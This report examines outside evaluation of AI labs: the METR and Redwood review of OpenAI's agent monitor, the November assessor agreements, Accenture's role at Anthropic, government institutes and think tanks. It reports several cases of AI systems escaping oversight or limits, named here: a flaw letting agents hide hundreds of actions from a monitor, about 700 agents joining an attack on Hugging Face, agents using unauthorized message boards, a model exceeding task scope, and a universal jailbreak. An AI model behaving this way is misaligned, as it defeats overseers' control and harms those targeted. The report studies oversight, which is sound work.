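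A separate review is better evidence of what evaluators can achieve. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The review is the most likely cause of these repairs because the patches address its specific findings, but OpenAI was already expanding the system and might have found some of the flaws itself.

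Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. The review probably made OpenAI's monitoring system safer, but METR and Redwood have not verified the patches, and the only evidence that OpenAI made them is its own statement.

### Altman's pledge and the November agreements

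On September 12, Altman promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what these assessors may see, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different points in training. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz points out that the company did not mention Altman's pledge.

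Assessors have extensive access in some areas, but they have to stay within a scope agreed with OpenAI and receive what the company considers necessary for it. By contrast, an employee who notices something odd can usually ask a colleague, search old messages and look at a different system.

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Its staff worked with OpenAI on the company's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which reported such behavior in controlled tests and tried a way to reduce it. Apollo's *Scheming research* also lists evaluations of models from OpenAI and Meta. In July 2026, Apollo reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Apollo therefore knows OpenAI's models well, but it has also done joint research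 with the company it is assessing.

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models did not attempt it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, especially those for post-training, the later stage of training in which a lab shapes how a model behaves. If those tests are poor, a model that passes them may still be dangerous.

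Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behavior, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a company that helps improve a lab's training is in a weak position to judge the result.

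METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. It will look for misbehavior, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

Several terms of the four agreements are unclear, including whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
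| Question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in the largest training run, and what did OpenAI miss? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | What do a model's internal workings show about problems in training? |
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Unclear |
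| Team | Six people | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access to staff | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with others | Unclear | Pre-approved researchers | Embedded with OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | Unclear | None, apart from free use of models | Unclear | Unclear |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
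| What the public gets | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | Findings, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Some findings as the work progresses |

### What Apollo may repeat and what METR may study

Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo can confirm this from the monitor's logs, it can publish the finding. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but may not repeat what the engineer said.

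A rule like this makes sense because engineers misremember things, and a casual remark should be checked before it becomes a published finding. An attestation also puts the company on record, so a false one could embarrass it later. Wijk and colleagues did something similar in August, when they attributed to OpenAI the many facts they could not confirm. But the rule works best for information recorded in files Apollo can see. A manager's spoken instruction to ignore a warning might not be recorded anywhere, and if OpenAI declined to attest to it, the public would learn only that the company had declined to attest to something.

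METR's scope is narrower than it wanted. Its October proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, has three parts. METR would analyze a developer's internal incidents and check whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. It would also assess whether the developer's agents could do serious harm undetected, and measure how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. Mother Jones reports that METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's for experiments on unreleased models.

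OpenAI agreed to let METR conduct an alignment assessment of one training run. METR may set its own priorities within that run, but the agreement does not include the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed, a difference OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. A broader review of OpenAI's monitoring depends on a further agreement about scope, and the announced work does not include the measurement of research speed that METR carried out at Anthropic.

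OpenAI does not explain in its footnote why it chose the smaller scope. CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators carrying proprietary information to rivals, which would be a reason to start with a smaller scope. That worry is a weaker reason for leaving out incidents, because OpenAI had already let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

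OpenAI negotiated these agreements during a public dispute with three of its former safety researchers. It had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang about a week before they published a letter on October 8. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Both men say OpenAI objected to their contact with outsiders. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He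 took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* adds that, according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes OpenAI's full statement. OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It promised to go ahead with outside assessors and agreed with the researchers that labs should preserve the ability to monitor their models.

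KJZZ reports that Balesni called the dismissals a pretext. He and Korbak believe the real reason was their stance on safety. OpenAI says the reason was how they handled sensitive information, but it has not published evidence that they shared anything they shouldn't have. One of the researchers' fears did not come true, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month.

The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the two employees. Both have said that OpenAI cited their contact with outside evaluators when it dismissed them, and the company has not said publicly what information they mishandled. Remaining employees have read these claims, and a cautious engineer might answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible.

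### Objections to the November terms

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the assessors could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thought only two of the four could really talk to employees, which she considers important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

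Slack messages would help answer questions that a model's records cannot. OpenAI has described agents using unauthorized message boards in training starting in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Transcripts can show what those agents did, but messages between employees are more likely to show who noticed, whom they told and why the training continued. OpenAI's reply, as Boise State Public Radio reports it, does not mention Slack. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, stressed that these assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

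OpenAI answered the complaint about pre-approved contacts more directly, saying that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. That should help an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but it does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern quietly, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI can in many cases also approve each member of an assessor's team.

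Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most serious criticism, and Amodei had put that task first when he proposed embedded evaluators. OpenAI could break a promise about when to delay a model even if Apollo found no sign of scheming and Transluce approved of the tests. OpenAI's general defense is that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

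The lack of standards would explain why the four agreements differ, but not why they fall short of Altman's own description. Anthropic had published terms a month earlier that OpenAI could have copied. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz thinks the program could still lead to the promised access. He also welcomed OpenAI's later release of data on how well its successive models predict text, which gives outsiders another way to track its progress.

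### Whether evaluators help labs carry on

Opponents of evaluation regimes object that evaluators lend labs legitimacy without stopping them. This objection assumes that a credible evaluator improves a lab's standing with officials and the public, that the evaluator cannot make the lab hold back, and that without this improved standing the lab would face enough pressure to restrain it.

Good evidence suggests that labs and officials see evaluation as an alternative to slowing down. CNA reports that labs, experts and the Trump administration have all promoted it as a way to advance AI safely without slowing development. OpenAI can cite its four agreements when asked how it is keeping its commitments under the White House accord.

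None of the four assessors can block a release or halt training. The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. After six hours of expert testing, it found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fixed the vulnerability, but that the institute could not properly test the final version. The institute's involvement might have reassured people about safeguards it could not verify.

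ITPro reports that OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI announced this as its own conclusion, so the decision is not evidence that outside evaluators can get a release delayed.

The assumption that evaluators reduce pressure on labs has the least support. Inviting investigators in did not protect OpenAI from legal action, as California sued the company at about the time it announced the agreements. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The investigators had agreed to a narrow scope that excluded whether the attack was part of a pattern.

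The evaluators' best reply is that their findings increase the pressure on labs. The public knows that about 700 agents joined the attack because OpenAI let three outsiders read the transcripts. METR's study of Anthropic had a similar effect, even with important parts redacted. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the study led many people to expect faster progress, and Boise State Public Radio reports that some people in the field now want regulation to stop AI from building more powerful AI. If METR had refused to work with labs, its critics would have had less evidence for their case.

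This reply depends on evaluators publishing alarming findings as readily as reassuring ones. Wijk and colleagues' footnote gives some reason to doubt that they always will, but Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions offers some protection.

Evaluators could change the expected delay to OpenAI's next model by changing the chance that lawmakers act. To use invented numbers, suppose that without evaluators there is a 20 percent chance of a law that would delay the model by 90 days, which makes the expected delay 18 days. If the evaluators reassure lawmakers and the chance falls to 15 percent, the expected delay falls to 13.5 days, and the evaluators would have to obtain 4.5 days of delay themselves to make up the difference. If their findings alarm lawmakers and the chance rises to 25 percent, the expected delay rises to 22.5 days, even if OpenAI never delays a model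 at an evaluator's request.

Legislative records could help settle the dispute. The opponents have a strong case if officials cite embedded evaluations when they drop or weaken a bill, and the evaluators do if officials cite their findings when they pass one. OpenAI's internal schedules would also help, by showing whether a critical finding ever moved a release date that had already been set. Comparing labs with and without embedded evaluators would be less conclusive, because a lab that invites evaluators in may already be more cautious.

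If Apollo began when OpenAI signed the agreements, its four months will end in mid-March 2027, and its reports will show how heavily OpenAI redacts a finding it dislikes. Transluce's second assessment may be more revealing because it is still only an intention. If the first assessment finds serious gaps in OpenAI's tests and OpenAI still grants Transluce the broader access they have discussed, other evaluators will see that they can criticize the company and still gain access. If OpenAI instead cancels the second assessment, they will have reason to soften their reports.

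## Commercial auditors and government testing institutes

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, nearly four weeks before it announced METR's team. Accenture has about 799,000 employees and helps businesses and governments use AI. An official who distrusts METR because of its friends and donors might accept Accenture more easily. Officials may also prefer government institutes that test AI models, because these answer to ministers rather than donors.

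### Accenture's two businesses with Anthropic

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Accenture says Faculty has tested models for some leading labs and developed an early warning system for Britain's National Health Service during the COVID-19 pandemic.

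Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's share would average at least $200 million a year, nearly three times the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months. Anthropic says its investment will build capacity in independent evaluation, while Accenture describes its own more broadly as an investment in AI safety, which could cover a lot of other work.

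Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for the evaluation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the lab said it did this because the work is urgent, and that it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model. They also launched a joint product for chief information officers and agreed to invest together in a center for designing new services. Accenture therefore sells projects built on the model it evaluates. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that neither company's press release on the evaluation addressed this potential conflict of interest.

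Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a comparable partnership with OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, a few days earlier. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the evaluation agreement also leaves Accenture free to work with other developers in a similar role. These ties make Accenture less likely to favor Anthropic over OpenAI, but they give it a reason to be lenient with both.

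### The evaluators' open letter

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, an industry group called AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with conditions that Accenture does not appear to meet. The letter had more than 100 signatories at first and more than 200 by October. They signed in a personal capacity, and they disagree about so much that a lab would have trouble dismissing them as doomers. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, is well known for doubting such predictions. Another signatory, Vinh Nguyen, was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency.

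The table sets the five conditions beside what Anthropic and Accenture have disclosed.

| Condition | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Independence: the evaluator has full editorial control, no lab owns or governs it, it has no "other significant commercial business" with labs, and its pay does not depend on its findings | Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic |
| Variety: labs embed several organizations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree | Anthropic also works with METR and others |
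| Transparency: evaluators disclose their methods, access and findings, can speak to the lab's board, and face only a narrow, time-limited redaction process | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluator firms |
| Protection from retaliation, including funding that would survive an unflattering report | Anthropic pays for the work directly |
| Access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including one-on-one conversations with staff | Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's |

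The signatories do not define "significant", but the word clearly fits a business group with 30,000 trained staff. Some signatories, including the heads of Transluce and Vals AI and a member of METR's policy staff, have their own interest in this condition because their organizations could lose work or influence to a large consultancy. The condition is still sensible. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited.

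The letter's condition on redactions may be its weakest, because it lets labs protect "critical interests in intellectual property". Anthropic could have used this exception to defend many of its cuts to METR's November study.

### What Accenture could lose

Financial auditing shows the risk of using evaluators that have other business with the companies they assess. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. The paper also cites research showing that such incentives systematically bias audits toward findings that please managers.

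Accenture has about 9,000 clients and had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small evaluator could survive losing its only large contract. It also has reason to look for dangerous flaws, because if Claude broke into a bank's systems after Accenture had installed it there, the bank would blame Accenture too.

Accenture sells Claude projects to other companies, which gives it a stronger motive to get a flaw fixed than to publicize it. A published report that Claude escapes its controls could frighten those customers, while a private warning to Anthropic would protect sales. Accenture may therefore be well placed to get safeguards repaired, but it is less suited to telling the public what went wrong or supporting a long delay.

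Anthropic may also control what Accenture publishes. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, describes talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict editorial control over evaluators as late as October 5. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it could comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms got to know its models. It is unclear whether Faculty counts as new. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because "evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report".

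Accenture expects to spend far more than METR, but it ranks below METR in Anthropic's three tiers and has weaker terms. Anthropic apparently did not need to offer full independence to attract an evaluator that also wanted Anthropic's business.

The labs have also discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The rule would be meant to protect trade secrets, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on a single lab. It would also disrupt Accenture's plan to serve several developers and METR's existing work at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

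Accenture's main advantage over METR is political, because an official can accept its findings without seeming to side with people who want AI stopped. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who have questioned METR's independence. Accenture's financial conflict of interest is larger than METR's, but that kind of conflict is familiar in business. Accenture could carry a lab's assurances to officials, but critics of the labs have much less reason to trust it, and activists would probably not believe the assurances.

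### Vals AI and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute

Vals AI is a company that tests how well models do legal, financial and other professional work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that develops methods and standards for auditing labs. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals AI, and Miles Brundage, the head of AVERI, signed the open letter.

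Vals AI is the easier of the two for a lab to accept, because a good score helps sell a model. A lab could lose customers over a bad score, but labs usually respond by making the model more capable. Accurate capability measurements can help officials see when a model needs stronger safeguards, though they do not show whether a lab keeps its safety promises.

AVERI wants auditors to check labs' claims using information that is not public. It has proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would work even if someone were trying to deceive the auditor.

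In August 2026, AVERI also tested double-blind evaluation with Google's Gemini. In this kind of evaluation, the evaluator cannot see the model's inner workings and the lab cannot see the test. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains why this is difficult. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, can stop a cloud provider from reading a customer's data or secretly running different code, but a double-blind test needs the same guarantees between two users of one machine.

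In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to learn who is richer without revealing their fortunes. One solution is to agree on open-source code, let the enclave run it and see only the answer. This fails when each side must add secret code, as a lab does to run its model and an evaluator does to grade the answers. AVERI's report proposes a workaround.

The method could make labs more willing to accept a critical evaluator, since it reduces the risk of leaks to rivals. It also stops a lab from training a model on the test questions. But it is suited to testing a model, so an evaluator who wants to know why managers ignored a warning still has to read documents and interview people.

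Better methods will not help much if labs allow too little time to use them. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model over five business days but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluations, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR reports these figures from SecureBio's disclosure, which AEF-1 encouraged it to publish, but the standard did not get SecureBio more time. Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements could change this.

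### What the government institutes can do

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have more standing with officials than any private evaluator, because they are part of the government. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Neither institute has the legal power to make a lab hand over a model or to block a release. They rely on voluntary agreements, such as those CAISI's predecessor signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release.

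Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February, and the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June. The international network of such institutes also dropped the word and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AISI, 2026). Officials apparently wanted to keep the tests but avoid the associations that "safety" had acquired. A nonprofit's findings may be better received if it describes its work as security or measurement.

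CAISI's tests have led to at least one documented fix. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

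CAISI's tests almost certainly prompted this repair, though the account comes from OpenAI. OpenAI sacrificed little by making it, since fixing a bug in a day also protects customers and sales. The episode shows that a government tester can get safeguards repaired, but not whether one could persuade a lab to delay a profitable model. The British institute could not confirm that OpenAI's fix for GPT-5.5 had worked.

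*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations do harm by moving the burden of proof away from AI companies. If a government tester has four days to find a danger and fails, the lab can treat the result as permission to release the model. Under a stricter system, the lab would have to show that the model was safe, and a short or inconclusive test would count against the lab. The objection applies to both institutes, which cannot make a lab wait for them to finish their work.

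### Mediating with one's own government

A government institute can convey technical findings from a lab to officials better than almost anyone. It can brief ministers privately and handle secret information, and no one will accuse it of stoking fear to raise money. It will find it much harder to convey the public's demands to its own government, because the officials who receive them also control its budget, leadership and name.

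In a statement on international work, NIST (2026) said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and that it works closely with industry to develop ways of measuring AI. Those are normal duties for a government agency, but they would make it difficult for CAISI to tell the public that the government was being reckless.

Outsiders also struggle to find out what the government does with its access. In June 2026, the White House issued an executive order supported by a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. Three months later, the framework was still unpublished. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked President Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process. Even if these reviews have made labs more careful, the public can't tell which concessions the labs made.

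The British institute is freer to criticize Washington, but its work depends on Washington's cooperation. The Trump administration blocked American labs from giving the institute early access to models, then lifted the block on October 11, 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Such a block can leave a lab unable to get a British test even if it wants one. On October 13, around 400 scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing advanced AI systems and keep a registry of serious security incidents. Such a body would depend less on any one government but would need several to agree.

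### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

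The accord does not specify how auditors should do this work. A company could invite several nonprofits to stay for a year, or pay a consultant for a brief review, and claim either way to have kept its word. Without other rules, each lab chooses its own auditor and decides what access to give. Funding is also unsettled. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?"

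The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump has called it "morally binding". A lab that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. It might also draw the attention of the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission has opened an inquiry into the industry, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but it would struggle to show that a lab had broken a promise this vague. Evaluators can cite the accord when asking for an invitation, but it gives them no basis for demanding better terms.

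### Who would choose the auditors

Legislators could set the terms that the accord leaves out. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement, but that alone does not make the auditor independent. Independence depends largely on who picks the auditor.

Suppose five licensed auditors each have an 80 percent chance of rejecting a dangerous model and make their mistakes independently. These numbers are invented. If a regulator assigns one auditor at random, the model has a 20 percent chance of passing. If the lab can instead hire all five in secret and publish only a favorable result, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, even though the auditors are just as skilled and honest.

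California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defense against some lawsuits over harm its model caused. That defense would also have given developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier. Andrew Freedman's nonprofit Fathom has promoted legislation of this kind, and Freedman also signed the evaluators' letter.

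AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required auditors to enroll with a state agency, to which the public could report misconduct. A register would help people find out about a bad auditor, but enrollment is a much weaker check than examining the auditor's skill or finances. California's two-year legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to reintroduce either bill if it did not become law.

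The FRONTIER Act would have experts outside the labs judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill partly because it would create a market for this work, which could attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. A larger market would ease the shortage of evaluators, but it would also bring in more firms that need the labs' business. The bill would therefore do most to make verifiers independent if someone other than the lab assigned and paid them.

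European rules leave companies less choice. According to NPR, the EU's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie note that the accompanying code of practice goes further and requires independent assessments in some situations, though companies can decline to sign it.

Pooled funding would remove some of the pressure on auditors, because an auditor paid from a common fund has less to fear from any one company it inspects. Koivula and Tlaie use Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as their model. These began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. But the boiler owners shared an interest in preventing explosions that could destroy their own property, while an AI lab may expect much of the damage from a catastrophe to fall on other people.

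A proposed industry regulator, which Sacks called "a DMV for AI" after the state offices that issue driving licenses, could pool fees in the same way. If the labs also chose its board, it could still discipline a single careless company, since the others would gain, but it would be much less likely to approve a rule that slowed them all down.

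## RAND, Georgetown's CSET and other policy think tanks

Think tanks study policy problems, publish proposals and brief the officials who might adopt them. Governments pay some of them for this work, so they can reach officials more easily than most evaluators or protesters can. But an intermediary has to do more than advise officials. It also has to carry offers between parties and get each to commit to something.

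RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, have all advised governments on advanced AI. All three have also taken money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

RAND dates from 1948 and runs four federally funded research centers for the US government. Matan Chorev, a former State Department official, heads its division on global and emerging risks. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), he compares the division's task to RAND's early work, when nobody was sure what nuclear weapons would mean for strategy. He warns that failing to prepare for AI could be catastrophic for "humanity itself". Many pause activists would agree, but officials are used to hearing such warnings from strategic planners.

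Federal agencies supplied about 71 percent of RAND's $469.7 million revenue in the 2025 financial year, according to its *How We're Funded*. Private companies supplied less than 1 percent. The larger corporate funders include Microsoft's Dutch business, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

RAND's AI work depends more on donors, who support much of the research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. The center also runs a project on AI and biosecurity with METR. Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* shows that $10.5 million of it came in October, for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. That same month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that RAND had helped write.

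Six weeks before the order, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, warned a Senate subcommittee that no part of government had clear responsibility for stopping an AI system that would predictably kill millions of people (Alstott, 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). He wanted an agency with the authority to say, "we're not going to let that AI go out."

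Section 4 of the order required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about the training and the results of their safety tests. That December, Politico reported that Alstott and his colleagues had given the White House substantial drafts, especially for this section. Republican senator Ted Cruz repeated the report in a hostile letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published.

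RAND's spokesperson replied that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had said that RAND helped with it. RAND therefore acknowledges contributing and disputes only how much. It also says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever sponsors it.

Cruz claimed that the order included all six policy recommendations from Alstott's testimony, but it gave no agency the power to block a release, which was the most demanding thing Alstott asked for. The drafts are much better evidence of influence than any overlap with the testimony, which is weak evidence because RAND was already advising the White House and may have recommended what officials were willing to do.

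The October gift cannot have prompted Alstott's testimony, which came before it, although Open Philanthropy had also given RAND money in April. Open Philanthropy explained a later gift by saying that Matheny's past work had impressed it. A donor that picks people who already share its concerns doesn't need to tell them what to write. Officials may still have trusted RAND's advice because the government pays for most of its research, without realizing that a donor with strong views on AI risk was paying for much of this part of it.

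RAND also had ties to the labs that the order would affect. Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust while his staff worked on the order. He stepped down in December 2023, though Cruz still called him a trustee in his September 2024 letter. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

In January 2024, the White House said it had used the order to make developers report their safety test results. Developers had to disclose them only to officials, and the requirement lasted about a year. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and Fortune (2025) quotes his administration's complaint about "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Two RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and had urged Congress to consider more permanent measures. CAISI, which the Commerce Department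 set up after the order, survived the revocation.

### CSET and the chip controls

CSET opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy to give policymakers technical analysis of AI and other technologies that affect national security. Matheny was its founding director. According to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he had previously run the intelligence agencies' advanced research program, and he later led White House policy on technology and national security before moving to RAND.

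CSET's clearest influence was on export controls. Saif Khan, a researcher there, studied the supply chain for advanced chips and found that China depended on a few foreign companies for the machines that make them. He argued in his reports that the United States and its allies should restrict sales of these machines. Khan then joined the National Security Council, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He later worked at Commerce. Schneider, in *The Case for DUV Controls*, calls Khan perhaps his favorite example of someone whose published research became policy.

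Khan told Schneider that when he was at CSET, few people cared about AI or chip policy, so researchers had time to prepare ideas before officials wanted them. He said National Security Council staff spend their days on emergencies, and someone who arrives without a plan may never find time to make one. Officials also hear conflicting claims from companies with different interests, he said, and need their own expertise to judge between them.

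Khan wrote the proposals and went on to help carry them out, which is strong evidence that CSET's research mattered. But there might have been controls without him, because American officials were already pressing the Netherlands to stop the sale of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China before his main reports appeared. His research probably did more to shape the controls than to bring them about.

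The controls reduce American chip companies' sales and limit what Chinese labs can build, but they do not require OpenAI or Anthropic to disclose, fix or delay anything. A larger lead over China could make it easier for American labs to slow down, or they could use it to go faster. Khan has since left government to start the Center for Technology and Statecraft. Its first major report projects that stopping exports of chipmaking tools now could leave China producing roughly one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s.

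CSET has also had trouble criticizing a lab while staying close to it. Helen Toner, one of its directors, was on OpenAI's board in October 2023 when she co-wrote a CSET paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavorably with Anthropic's. Sam Altman objected. The board dismissed him the following month for reasons that went well beyond the paper, and Toner left the board after he returned.

### GovAI and the European code

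GovAI began in 2018 as a research group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to study how institutions could manage the arrival of advanced AI. It became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Open Philanthropy has been one of its main funders. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, went to Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who helped build the organization, went to OpenAI and then to Britain's AI Security Institute.

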